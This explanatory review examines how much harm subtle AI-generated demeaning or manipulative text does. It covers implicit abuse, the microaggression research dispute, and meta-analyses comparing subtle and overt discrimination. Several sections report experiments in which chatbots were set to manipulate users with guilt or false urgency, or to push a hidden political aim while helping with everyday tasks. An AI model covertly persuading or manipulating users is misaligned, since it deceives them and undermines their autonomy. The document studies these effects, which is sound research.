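# How Much Harm Subtle AI-Generated Offensive or Manipulative Text Does

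## What counts as subtle harm and how it is measured

AI writing tools, such as chatbots, autocomplete and editing assistants, can insult a group of people or push a reader towards an opinion without doing so openly. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much harm such text does, but they have used "harm" to mean quite different things.

Two invented pairs of examples show the difference between overt and subtle text. A chatbot helping a manager write a staff review might produce "Older workers are bad with new software" or "She picked up the new software remarkably fast for her age." Both sentences reflect the same belief about older people, but a manager challenged over the second can call it praise. In the other pair, a town plans to charge drivers for entering the centre. One user asks a chatbot for the case in favour and gets an argument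 labelled as one. Another asks for help with a household budget and finds, between the advice on groceries and rent, a remark that commuting costs will stay unpredictable until the town brings in the charge.

Subtle text, also called implicit text, implies an insult, stereotype or persuasive aim that explicit text would state, which leaves room to deny it. Researchers who build abuse-detection software have used this distinction for years. *Understanding Abuse* (2017), an early typology, counts language as explicit when its potential to be abusive is unambiguous, as with a slur, and as implicit when a reader needs context to see the abuse, as when "them" stands for an ethnic group. *Latent Hatred* (2021) lists sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution as the usual devices. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives a milder example, "Someone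 of your background must find this task challenging." "Subtle" describes the wording and not the strength of the message, so a code word for a slur is implicit even when it is vicious.

### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Both are likely to shape, reinforce or change what a person believes, prefers or does. Rational persuasion does this through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which creates a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate by playing on guilt or fear without saying anything false.

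El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both giving people reasons and manipulating them. The narrower everyday sense, which excludes manipulation, is more useful for judging harm. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them.

In practice the two categories are hard to separate, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The remark in the household budget is hard to classify for another reason. It is stealth persuasion, in which the chatbot argues for a position while giving ordinary help and doesn't tell the user that this is the aim. The remark may be true, and the user could check it, but a user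 who doesn't know the chatbot is arguing for something has little reason to check. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert, so stealth persuasion with accurate facts falls somewhere between the two categories.

### Four kinds of harm

The text may distress the person it targets. The woman in the staff review, for example, feels belittled by the line about her age. Researchers measure distress by asking people how they feel, or with questionnaires on symptoms such as low mood. Distress is the main concern of research on microaggressions, which are brief, often ambiguous slights said to convey a demeaning message about a person's group.

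Onlookers may become more prejudiced. For example, a colleague who reads the review might think slightly less of older workers in general, and an attitude survey might detect that change.

Users may change their own beliefs or behaviour, as when the man with the household budget ends up in favour of the charge. This change is not necessarily harmful, since he might have agreed after a fair debate. Honest reasons do not guarantee a good result either. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an AI system that rationally persuades someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder.

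Finally, somebody may make a worse decision about a person. For example, a director may read the review and promote someone younger. The woman has then lost the promotion, even if she never sees the sentence or feels any distress and the director's general view of older workers hasn't changed.

Evidence for one of these harms is not evidence for the others. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, tested two of them with image search, not text. They randomly assigned 600 people to mock photo-search pages whose errors fitted a gender stereotype (such as pictures of women wrongly returned for "oven"), ran against the stereotype, or involved none. Afterwards, the groups did not differ measurably in their beliefs about women, their attitudes or how they labelled pictures. Wang and colleagues think the wider effects may be too slow and diffuse for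 one short session to detect. In a separate study, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each type of error, from 0 to 9. Women rated the stereotyped errors about one point more harmful than the neutral ones, while men showed no clear difference.

### Why a missed or offensive text is not yet a harm

Much of the research on subtle text doesn't measure any of the four harms. A typical study shows that a classifier, meaning software that sorts text into categories such as abusive and harmless, misses implied insults. Such text could therefore get past a filter and someone might read it, but the study doesn't show how it would affect that reader.

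Ratings have a similar limit. A panel that calls a sentence offensive is reporting its own judgement, which may not match the reaction of the people the sentence is about. Researchers' intuitions are no more reliable. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people which of 80 common objects carried a gender stereotype, and only 13 objects got a yes from more than half of them. Nobody picked the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated its link with men as a stereotype.

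Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, trace the confusion to AI researchers using the word "harm" both for what a system does and for what happens in the world as a result. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between the words someone says, what the person does by saying them, and the effect that follows. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and the effect is that another person passes the salt. In the same way, a staff review may stereotype an employee, who may then lose a promotion as an effect. Some effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, don't appear in a system's outputs, so Corvi and colleagues suggest studying people's behaviour over time instead.

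A chatbot can use manipulative tactics more often without being measurably more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them read one-sided information cards on a question of public policy, investment or health. The others discussed the question with a chatbot that tried to influence them. Some chatbots were instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, while others had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear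 and guilt were associated with less movement towards the chatbot's side. In finance and health, the manipulative instructions did have a larger effect on some measures. For the policy chatbots, though, using the number of manipulative replies as the measure of harm would have produced the wrong ranking.

A principled objection to this approach is that manipulative or demeaning text can be harmful in itself, whatever its consequences. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation injures a person's autonomy whether or not it succeeds. They call this process harm, and distinguish it from the outcome harm that may follow. Corvi and colleagues argue that a demeaning output entrenches a social hierarchy as soon as a system produces it. Both are reasonable views about what is wrong with such text, but they give little help in measuring how much harm it does, because they count both a clumsy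 attempt that nobody believed and one that cost a person their savings as harmful.

### What each kind of study can show

In *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and pooled three correlational results from them, finding a strong association between seeing hateful material and being a victim of it. The correlation alone doesn't show why the two go together. Seeing hate may raise the risk of becoming a victim, but it is at least as likely that people see more hate because they are being attacked, or that long hours online explain both.

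A randomised experiment can show whether subtle text causes harm. Researchers randomly assign people to read the subtle text or an explicit or neutral version, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the text. The setting is artificial, though, because the researchers pay people to read something they might have skipped, and usually measure the result minutes later. Akbulut and colleagues also could not ethically set out to do real harm, so they measured small stand-ins, such as whether American participants would give part of a $3 bonus to an invented charity.

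A field experiment still assigns people at random but lets them go about their normal activities. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), for example, tested a slanted chatbot on people who were using it for everyday tasks. This design accounts for the many people who never see the text or pay no attention to it. It also tends to be slow and expensive, and its result covers only one product and one topic.

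### Reading effect sizes

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The usual one is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The *Procedures Handbook* of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, defines the calculation for a version called Hedges' g:

g = (average of the exposed group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD within the groups

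with a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the result translates into a percentile. What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures Handbook, Version 4.0* gives the example of a gain of 0.4 SD, which takes an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 66th.

Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. They found that a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take the same person to about the 64th.

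An average effect should also be reported with its margin of error. Madriaza and colleagues pooled eight experiments on negative attitudes and found that exposure to hate worsened attitudes towards the targeted groups by an average of 0.41 SD. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.82, so the true average could be close to zero or large.

Correlational studies report r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is only 4% for an r of 0.20. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* calls the squaring misleading and rates 0.20 as a medium effect, of some practical use even in the short run. At that r, a person above the median on one measure has about a 56% chance of being above the median on the other, compared with 50% if there were no link. On the same benchmarks, an r of 0.05 is very small for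 a single event but may matter if the event keeps recurring. The hidden persuasion effect, converted to r, is about 0.02. Small effects can add up, but they can also fade between exposures, so a claim that they accumulate needs evidence.

### Reach multiplied by effect

An effect size describes what happens to an average person in a study. To compare the harm that two kinds of text do across a population, a simple product is enough to start with:

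harm = people reached × exposure rate × effect on those exposed × severity and duration

"People reached" means everyone who uses the system, and the exposure rate is the share of those users who see the text at least once in ordinary use. Suppose a general assistant sometimes includes a slanted remark in its advice, while a small companion app argues the same point forcefully. All the numbers are invented.

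| | General assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Exposure rate | 5% | 50% |
| People exposed | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Effect on each | 0.02 SD | 0.4 SD |
| Severity and duration | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Although the app's effect on each person is twenty times as strong as the assistant's, the assistant does two and a half times as much harm in total. But this ranking is easily reversed. If the app's effect lasted three times as long, its total harm score would rise from 4,000 to 12,000, above the assistant's 10,000.

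Multiplying exposure by effect also assumes that half a million tiny shifts can outweigh ten thousand large ones. This is plausible for votes in a close election but much less so for distress, since a slight that everyone forgets by the evening may not add up to anything, however many people receive it. The multiplication can also count exposure twice, because field experiments normally report an average over everyone assigned to the text, including those who never saw it.

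Companies know how many people use their products, and experiments measure the effect on those exposed, at least for some kinds of text. The exposure rate is usually missing, and it may matter most. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Research on hate has a similar gap. According to Madriaza and colleagues, most of it measures how much hateful content exists, not how it affects people. Duration is often unknown too, because few researchers follow up with participants months later. Severity is partly a value judgement, since no experiment can settle how many hurt feelings weigh as much as one lost job.

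## The dispute over microaggression research

Psychologists disagree sharply about what the research on microaggressions shows, and above all about whether these slights damage mental health.

### From Pierce to Sue

Chester Pierce, a psychiatrist at Harvard, coined the word "microaggression" in 1970 for the seemingly minor put-downs that Black Americans met in daily life. He thought these added up and kept Black people resigned to a lower status. Few researchers used the term until 2007, when Derald Wing Sue, a counselling psychologist at Columbia University, and several colleagues published an influential article on it. Their definition covered everyday slights against people of colour, whether or not anyone intended them. Researchers have since applied the idea to other groups, including women and sexual minorities. *Microaggressions towards people affected by mental health problems* (Barber,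 Gronholm and colleagues, 2019) describes its application to people with mental illness.

Sue and colleagues distinguished three types:

- A microassault is an open and usually deliberate attack, such as calling someone a racial slur.
- A microinsult demeans a person's background by implication. The standard example is a White professor telling a Black student, with evident surprise, "You are so articulate."
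- A microinvalidation dismisses what a person thinks or has lived through. For example, a Black couple complain of poor service in a restaurant, and their White friends tell them not to be so oversensitive.

Microassaults are explicit, so a study that adds all three types together doesn't measure subtle insult alone.

Sue and colleagues also claimed that the two subtler types do more damage to mental health than microassaults. They reasoned that the target of an ambiguous remark has no good way to respond. Someone who keeps quiet may grow resentful, while someone who objects may be told that no insult took place. In 2010 Sue wrote that microaggressions may harm people of colour more than hate crimes do. By then the idea of microaggressions was spreading beyond psychology, and universities and companies later began to train people to avoid them.

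### Lilienfeld's five premises

Scott Lilienfeld, a psychologist at Emory University, thought the training had run ahead of the science. Lilienfeld (2017), in *Microaggressions*, accepted that people do make subtle racial slights and that these may well hurt. The target was the research programme, which in Lilienfeld's view relied on five premises with very little support:

1. Researchers have defined microaggressions clearly enough to study them. Lilienfeld found the definition so loose that it took in many harmless remarks.
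2. Most or all members of minorities take them badly. Researchers had no systematic data on this, and work on stress suggests that reactions vary with personality.
3. They express hidden prejudice and aggression. No study had shown that people who make such remarks score higher on measures of either.
4. The recipient's word is enough to identify one. Almost every study relied on it, so nobody knew whether an observer would agree.
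5. They damage mental health. The studies showed that people who report many slights also report more distress, which is a correlation.

Lilienfeld added that most of these were gaps in the evidence and that later research might fill them. Monnica Williams, a psychologist at the University of Ottawa, thought much of it was there already. Williams (2020), in a reply also called *Microaggressions*, argued that the term is well defined and that studies tie microaggressions both to prejudice in the speaker and to mental health in the target. Lilienfeld (2019), in *Microaggression Research and Application*, answered point by point. (The dates look reversed because Williams's reply came out online in August 2019 and in print the following January.)

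### Fuzzy boundaries

Sue and colleagues let the recipient decide whether a microaggression has occurred. Lilienfeld imagines someone telling a minority student that, given her schooling, it is understandable that she finds the first year hard. One student might find this condescending and another might find it supportive, and the definition gives no way to decide whether the remark was a microaggression. Published lists also contradict each other. The microaggressions they describe include ignoring a student's raised hand and praising her answer as articulate, as well as supervisors criticising Black trainees and supervisors withholding criticism from them.

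Whether a remark is labeled a microaggression sometimes seems to depend on hindsight. In 2008 a voter told John McCain that she couldn't trust Barack Obama because he was an Arab, and McCain replied that Obama was a decent family man. Sue called the reply a major microaggression because it implied that most Muslim men are not decent family men. Lilienfeld reads it more simply, as an answer to the woman's general point that Obama was a bad person.

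Williams defines microaggressions more tightly, as "deniable acts of racism that reinforce pathological stereotypes and inequitable social norms", and adds that context is needed to recognise them. She also suggests a practical test of whether a sizeable share of people find the remark racially objectionable. She gives 30% as an illustrative figure, though she allows that 25% might be enough. As evidence that people agree, she cites a study in which 63 Black and White students rated 88 remarks and actions for racism. Lilienfeld replies that the researchers had already classed all 88 as microaggressions, so the study couldn't show whether students would tell them apart from harmless remarks.

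The new definition also prevents researchers from discovering a link between microaggressions and racism, because it already defines microaggressions as racist. Jussim points out in *The Dubious Science of Microaggressions* that the definition, taken literally, requires researchers to show that a particular remark strengthens a particular pathological stereotype.

Lilienfeld cites a survey that shows how much depends on the cut-off. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,300 Americans about seven remarks from Sue's writings. The table gives the share of respondents who did not find each of five of these remarks offensive.

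| Remark | Black respondents | Latino respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a recent immigrant that they speak good English | 67% | 77% |
| "I don't notice people's race" | 71% | 80% |
| "America is a melting pot" | 77% | 70% |
| "Everyone can succeed in this society if they work hard enough" | 77% | 89% |
| "America is the land of opportunity" | 93% | 89% |

If everyone else objected, the comment on an immigrant's English would offend 33% of Black respondents and 23% of Latino respondents, so at a 30% cut-off it would be a microaggression only to Black respondents. "I don't notice people's race" would offend 29% of Black respondents, which meets a 25% cut-off but not a 30% one. "Land of opportunity" would fall below both cut-offs, although the University of California had warned its staff against it. Most Black respondents found only one of the seven statements offensive, "You are a credit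 to your race."

This objection therefore holds against fixed lists of forbidden remarks, but it is weaker against the study of harm. Lilienfeld compares the 30% rule to saying that a face looks happy when 70% of observers disagree. The comparison works if the question is what the speaker meant. But if a remark upsets three people in ten, the other seven's disagreement doesn't change that, and a researcher can report the proportion without deciding whether the remark was a microaggression.

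### Prejudice in the speaker

Williams's best new evidence concerns the third premise. Kanter and colleagues (2017) asked 118 White students at a college in Kentucky to imagine themselves in five scenes with Black people. For each of 30 questionable remarks or actions, such as asking whether someone got into the college on a minority scholarship, the students rated how likely they would be to think it and to say or do it. Students with higher total ratings also scored higher on several measures of prejudice, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.45. Lilienfeld called this the first published evidence of such a link, and it answers part of the objection.

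It is less clear how much the study proves. Kanter and colleagues started with 46 items and dropped 16 because Black students did not rate them as possibly racist. More than half of the remaining 30 had no statistically significant link with prejudice when tested individually. Jussim and McNally, in *Research on Microaggressions and Their Impacts Assesses Neither Microaggressions nor Their Impacts*, treat those items as failures. This is too harsh, because with only 118 people, a single item needs a correlation of about 0.18 to be significant. If there were no link, chance would produce one or two significant items out of 30, but Kanter and colleagues found at least 13.

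Jussim and McNally make a better point, that the scale mostly recorded what students would think rather than what they would say or do. On the five-point scale, a 2 meant "I would think it but definitely wouldn't say/do it", and the average for 23 of the 30 items was below 2. A link between racially questionable thoughts and prejudice is not very surprising, and it doesn't show that the people who actually make such remarks are the prejudiced ones.

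The evidence linking microaggressions to aggression is even weaker. Williams discusses a 2018 study by Mekawi and Todd that found no consistent link between finding microaggressions acceptable and self-reported hostility. Her main argument is that racism is a form of violence, which makes microaggressions aggressive by definition. Lilienfeld, who prefers the term "inadvertent racial slights", asks what could count against such a claim.

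### Reliance on self-report

Most microaggression questionnaires ask respondents how often certain things have happened to them. One item describes a White person bumping into the respondent and failing to apologise, and another describes a shop assistant serving someone of a different ethnic group first. Such things happen to nearly everyone, so without knowing how often they happen to White people, a researcher can't tell how many of the incidents had anything to do with race.

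Lilienfeld's main worry was that personality could explain the link between reported microaggressions and poor mental health. People who are prone to anxiety, irritability and a sense of being a victim, a trait psychologists call negative emotionality, tend to read ambiguous events as hostile and are also more likely to report depression and anxiety. This alone could produce the link, even if everyone received the same number of slights. Some questionnaires make the problem worse by scoring an incident higher if it bothered the respondent.

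Lilienfeld also noticed that people who report one kind of slight tend to report the other kinds. That is odd if the slights come from people with no connection to each other, such as a taxi driver and a teacher. A hostile college or workplace might explain it, but so might a general tendency to see slights.

Williams replies that psychologists understand many conditions through what people say about their own states, so relying on self-report can't be disqualifying. This is true of distress, but it is less convincing for the remark that caused the distress, which someone else could have heard. She also presents three analyses that take into account neuroticism, which is closely related to negative emotionality. In two of them, neuroticism explained a good part of the link between perceived racial mistreatment and symptoms, and reported microaggressions explained a substantial further part.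 Lilienfeld answers that he had predicted roughly this in his 2017 paper, where he wrote that personality accounts for some but not all of the link, so the two are much closer on this point than their tone suggests.

A more radical criticism comes from outside that exchange. Cantu and Jussim, a law professor and a psychologist, argue in *Microaggressions, Questionable Science, and Free Speech* (2021) that psychologists' claims about which acts are microaggressions have little scientific basis. Jussim developed the argument with Richard McNally, a psychologist at Harvard. In their view, the studies measure perceptions of microaggressions and provide no direct evidence about the events themselves. They examine a 2025 review of research on racial microaggressions at work, which covered 26 qualitative studies and 14 surveys, all based on the targets' own accounts. The review also found five experiments,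 but these asked third parties to judge written scenes. In one scene, a manager used an ethnic slur, which is not a subtle offense.

Jussim and McNally are right to criticize claims about how common microaggressions are or what motivates them. Their argument proves less about distress, because a person who misreads a remark still feels hurt. But it does affect the choice of remedy. Changing the text makes sense if a different wording would have spared the person, but it won't help much if they would have felt slighted by almost any wording.

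Researchers can measure microaggressions as they happen, though the work is laborious. In a 2015 study, trained observers sat in community college classrooms and recorded microaggressions by teachers and students. The observers didn't measure the students' mental health, so even this study can't link the slights to distress.

### The causal claim about mental health

Both sides accept that reported microaggressions correlate with distress. Lui and Quezada's 2019 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.20, or 0.16 after correcting for unpublished results. But several explanations other than harm from microaggressions would produce the same figure. Distressed people may notice more slights, or remember them better. Open racism may cause the distress, and people who experience it may also encounter more microaggressions. Personality may affect both how many microaggressions people report and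 how distressed they are. In one study of self-reported discrimination, a broader category, neuroticism and hostility accounted for 42% of the association with depressive symptoms.

The strongest evidence on the other side is a diary study by Ong and colleagues (2013), which followed 152 Asian Americans for two weeks. When daily microaggressions increased, so did bad moods and physical complaints, even after the researchers controlled for neuroticism. Lilienfeld called the study a significant advance but criticised its neuroticism scale, which had only four items and none on feeling like a victim. Even with a better scale, a diary study can't easily separate the effect of a remark from the effect of a person's mood, because the same person reports both, and someone who wakes up in a low mood may take an ordinary remark badly.

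Torres and colleagues (2010) followed people for longer and found that those who reported others underestimating their ability had more symptoms of depression a year later. According to Barber and colleagues, the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how stressful people found their lives. This doesn't necessarily refute the causal claim, though it is often read that way. If slights make life more stressful and the stress then leads to depression, controlling for stress removes the effect the researchers are looking for. Lilienfeld raises the same problem about controlling for negative emotionality, and recommends reporting results with and without the control.

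These two studies also show that Jussim and McNally overstate their case when they write that all conclusions about impact come from cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at a single moment. Williams also overstates her case. She concludes that microaggressions are "traumatizing in their own right" from a regression in which a measure of them predicted trauma symptoms beyond a measure of general ethnic discrimination. Lilienfeld rightly objects that such a regression can't establish a cause. Williams's second reply, *Psychology Cannot Afford to Ignore the Many Harms Caused by Microaggressions*, cites many longitudinal studies of everyday discrimination. Those studies help establish the order of events, but everyday discrimination is not the same thing as an ambiguous remark.

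Randomised experiments would be the natural way to test whether microaggressions cause harm. Lui and Quezada found only two that measured people's own short-term emotional reactions, and neither detected a significant effect. Two null results don't rule out harm, especially the cumulative harm that Pierce had in mind, and it would be unethical to run an experiment that exposed people to insults for years. Whether microaggressions cause long-term harm therefore remains open, and later data have done less to answer this objection than any other.

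### When the speaker is a language model

Much of this dispute is about what the speaker meant. A language model that produces a demeaning sentence has no hidden prejudice or hostility for a questionnaire to detect. The philosophical essay *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* argues that such a system can't insult anyone in the full sense, because it lacks intent, but that people may still reasonably take offence. Lilienfeld's third premise therefore doesn't matter here, and researchers can study directly how the sentence affects its reader. Intent matters again when a person adopts the text. If a manager signs a staff review that a chatbot drafted, the employee will wonder what the manager meant by it.

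The measurement problem is also smaller for AI-generated text. A company can log the exact words, so researchers don't have to rely on the target's memory, and independent raters can read the same sentence. Researchers can find the missing base rates too. They might give a model the same notes about an older and a younger employee several hundred times, then count how often the reviews of each express surprise at the employee's competence. They can then randomly assign readers to see either the original sentence or a neutral rewrite, which deals with Lilienfeld's worry about personality.

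Some of the old difficulties would remain. The log doesn't contain the reader's past experience of racism, and Lilienfeld came to accept that such experience can help people notice cues that others miss. Researchers would also still rely largely on self-reports to measure distress.

A slight may hurt less from a machine than from a person. The second part of *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* asserts that a slur's artificial origin does not neutralise the harm, but this needs measuring. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision from AI than from a human, because they assume the AI was fairer. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* describes earlier research in which sexist hiring decisions caused less anger when an algorithm made them. In six studies of emotional support with 3,341 people,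 Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that participants worried less about being judged after getting support from AI than from a human, and a slight might sting less for the same reason. A weaker reaction is not necessarily better, however, since people who assume that a machine is fair may also fail to challenge it.

A machine can hurt people without insulting them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* describes an experiment in which a voice assistant misunderstood some users more often than others. Black participants who experienced many errors felt more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than Black participants who experienced few, while White participants showed no such reaction. The researchers suspect that the errors hurt Black participants more because they added to past experiences of miscommunication and racism.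 They did not test whether the same mistakes by a human listener would have done more harm.

*Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, directly compared how people react to rudeness when they believe it comes from a chatbot and when they believe it comes from a person. In the experiment, 104 people chatted for about four minutes with a partner who was either polite or rude. Half were told to expect a chatbot and half another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Rudeness made people more irritated and angry, but what they had been told about their partner made no significant difference. With about 50 people in each of these two groups, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

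The rude partner was also openly dismissive and didn't insult anyone's group. That kind of rudeness is unpleasant whoever it comes from. In Sue's explanation, by contrast, a microaggression does harm because the target wonders what the speaker really meant. A reader who is sure that a chatbot means nothing by its words may not have that doubt, so coming from a machine could reduce the harm of an ambiguous slight more than that of an open insult. To test this, an experiment would need to vary both how subtle the remark is and whether readers believe it came from a person or a chatbot.

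## Subtle and overt discrimination compared

Sue claims that ambiguous slights damage mental health more than open attacks do. Studies of microaggressions alone can't test this, because they don't compare the two. Some psychologists have compared subtle and overt discrimination directly, and others have run randomised experiments on discrimination in general or on open hate speech.

### Similar correlations at work

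*Not So Subtle* (Jones, Peddie and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that pooled 90 effect sizes from earlier studies of discrimination at work. It concluded that subtle discrimination was linked to poor health and problems at work about as strongly as overt discrimination was. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2023) lists the correlations, shown here without their minus signs.

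| Worse outcome in | Subtle discrimination | Overt discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Physical health | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Work (such as satisfaction and stress) | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.28 |

Jones and colleagues were arguing against a common belief that subtle discrimination matters less to its targets, and these figures count against that belief. But they don't show that one slight hurts as much as one insult, because a correlation depends on how common an experience is as well as how bad it is. Suppose 5% of a company's staff have suffered open abuse and score 1.3 SD worse than their colleagues on a distress questionnaire, while half the staff have met subtle slights and score 0.6 SD worse than the rest. The correlations with distress would be 0.27 for open abuse and 0.29 for slights, even though open abuse is associated with about twice as much distress per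 person. An employer might reasonably use the correlations to judge where most of the distress comes from, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a particular sentence does.

Emmer and colleagues also warn that each of these comparisons rests on very few effect sizes. Personality is another problem. *Workplace discrimination* (2018), a later meta-analysis, found that the links between discrimination and health shrank substantially after controlling for negative affectivity, which is much the same trait as the negative emotionality that worried Lilienfeld. An ambiguous remark leaves more room for interpretation than a slur, so personality may well inflate the figures for subtle discrimination more than those for overt discrimination.

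### Stronger links for open attacks

*Associations Between Microaggression and Adjustment Outcomes* (Lui and Quezada, 2019) pooled 72 samples with 18,718 people and found an average correlation of 0.20 between microaggressions and poor adjustment, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.23. The link was stronger for microassaults, the overt kind, than for microinsults and microinvalidations, which is the reverse of what Sue and colleagues had predicted.

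The two meta-analyses compared different things, so this result may not contradict Jones and colleagues. Jones and colleagues looked at workplaces, where people can lose their jobs for open abuse. If open abuse is rarer there, its correlation will be lower, as in the invented company. Lui and Quezada compared types of incident within research on microaggressions, in many settings. Their "microassault" category also differs slightly from overt discrimination, since it includes avoiding someone as well as calling them names. An overt incident could be somewhat more harmful than a subtle one, yet the difference might appear in only one of the meta-analyses.

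Neither result separates the effects of subtle and overt discrimination. People who meet a lot of subtle discrimination probably meet more of the overt kind too, and Lui and Quezada found very few studies that tested whether microaggressions predict distress once overt discrimination is taken into account. In the table, the correlations with mental health are 0.31 for subtle discrimination and 0.28 for overt. If reports of the two kinds correlate with each other at 0.8, a regression that includes both would give subtle discrimination a coefficient of 0.24 and overt discrimination only 0.09. Swapping the two starting correlations would be a tiny change, but it would reverse the ranking, so correlations this close can't show which kind causes the harm.

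*Overt and Subtle Discrimination and Psychological Well-Being* (Aral, Ceccon and colleagues, 2024) gives Sue's ordering some support. The researchers surveyed 323 American students from ethnic and racial minorities three times, starting at about the age of 18. Students who met more subtle discrimination as they started college reported more depressive symptoms four months later, while overt discrimination didn't predict depression, substance use or life satisfaction. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. But this was the only link they found in six tests, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such link about a quarter of the time. Overt discrimination may also have been too rare among these students to predict anything.

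Links between discrimination and distress tend to be weaker in studies that follow people over time than in studies that measure everything at once. *Racism as a Determinant of Health* (Paradies, Ben and colleagues, 2015) combined 293 studies of racism of all kinds and found a correlation of 0.23 with distress and other signs of poor mental health. The links with mental health were weaker in the longitudinal studies. This could mean that the harm fades, or that some of the link runs the other way, since, as Paradies and colleagues point out, ill people may perceive and report more racism.

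### Randomised experiments

Emmer and colleagues pooled only randomised experiments, which answers Lilienfeld's objection about causation for discrimination in general, but not for microaggressions in particular. Their 73 studies included 12,097 people and yielded 245 effects. In some studies, women received sexist feedback on a test or imagined a teacher giving them a bad mark because they were women. In others, participants wrote about a time they had suffered discrimination or read hostile tweets about Asian people.

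The average effect was g = −0.30, where the minus sign means worse mental health. The average person exposed to discrimination ended up at about the 38th percentile of the comparison group. Anger and hostility rose most, by 0.66 SD, and distress rose by 0.41 SD. Self-esteem, shame and similar feelings barely changed. Discrimination also did 0.32 SD more harm than stressful experiences unrelated to a person's group, so the effect wasn't just due to having an unpleasant time in a laboratory. Participants from a historically disadvantaged group that the experiment targeted were harmed more (0.34 SD) than others (0.16 SD), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

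These figures don't show whether subtle or overt discrimination is worse, because Emmer and colleagues did not compare them. Seven studies had separate groups for hostile sexism and for benevolent sexism, which praises women while treating them as weak or in need of protection. Because that contrast was not their subject, Emmer and colleagues averaged the two groups in each study, which affected 28 effects. Finding out which kind of sexism did more harm would require going back to the seven studies.

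Many experiments include a manipulation check, which tests whether participants perceived the discrimination at all. Emmer and colleagues also excluded studies that failed this check. That makes sense for estimating the effect of discrimination that people notice, but people often miss subtle remarks, and the exclusion removed those cases. The average may therefore be too high for an implied insult in the middle of a long document.

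Reading was a fairly common method. In 112 of the effects, participants met discrimination at second hand, by reading, watching, hearing or imagining it, and texts accounted for 41% of these. That makes about 46 effects out of 245. Some of the texts were themselves derogatory and others merely gave information about discrimination. Only one study dealt with discrimination online. Emmer and colleagues give no separate estimate for text, but the whole second-hand group had an average effect of 0.40 SD. (They also print 0.52 for it, which is probably a slip, since the same number appears for a smaller set of studies and doesn't sit in the middle of the confidence interval.)

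Oddly, discrimination that participants experienced in person had a smaller effect, 0.12 SD, which was not statistically significant. Emmer and colleagues suggest that ethical rules keep such encounters mild and that the encounters feel artificial. They think such constraints make their overall estimate conservative. But the estimate may also be too high, because people who are asked to imagine being humiliated and then rate their mood can easily guess what answer the researcher expects.

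All the studies measured mental health straight after the exposure, so they can't show whether anyone still felt worse the next day. None had a representative sample. On average 76% of participants were female, and where researchers recorded education, most samples consisted of students or graduates. The effects behind the pooled figure of 0.30 also varied widely. Only 13% of that variation came from random sampling error, while 37% came from differences between studies and 50% from differences between effects within the same study.

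### Single events and pervasive discrimination

Pierce thought that slights harm people by accumulating, and Emmer and colleagues' findings seem at first to support this. Single events worsened mental health by 0.25 SD and pervasive discrimination by 0.55 SD, a statistically significant difference.

In these experiments, "pervasive" refers to a belief about discrimination. In a single session, participants typically learned that people like them face discrimination often and in many parts of life. The experiments therefore measure the effect of believing that prejudice is everywhere, not the effect of experiencing discrimination repeatedly. Emmer and colleagues infer that the harm probably accumulates over time. Computer simulations can also add up the effects of repeated exposure, as researchers have done with opinion shifts from AI-edited posts, but the results depend on assumptions about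 how those effects fade.

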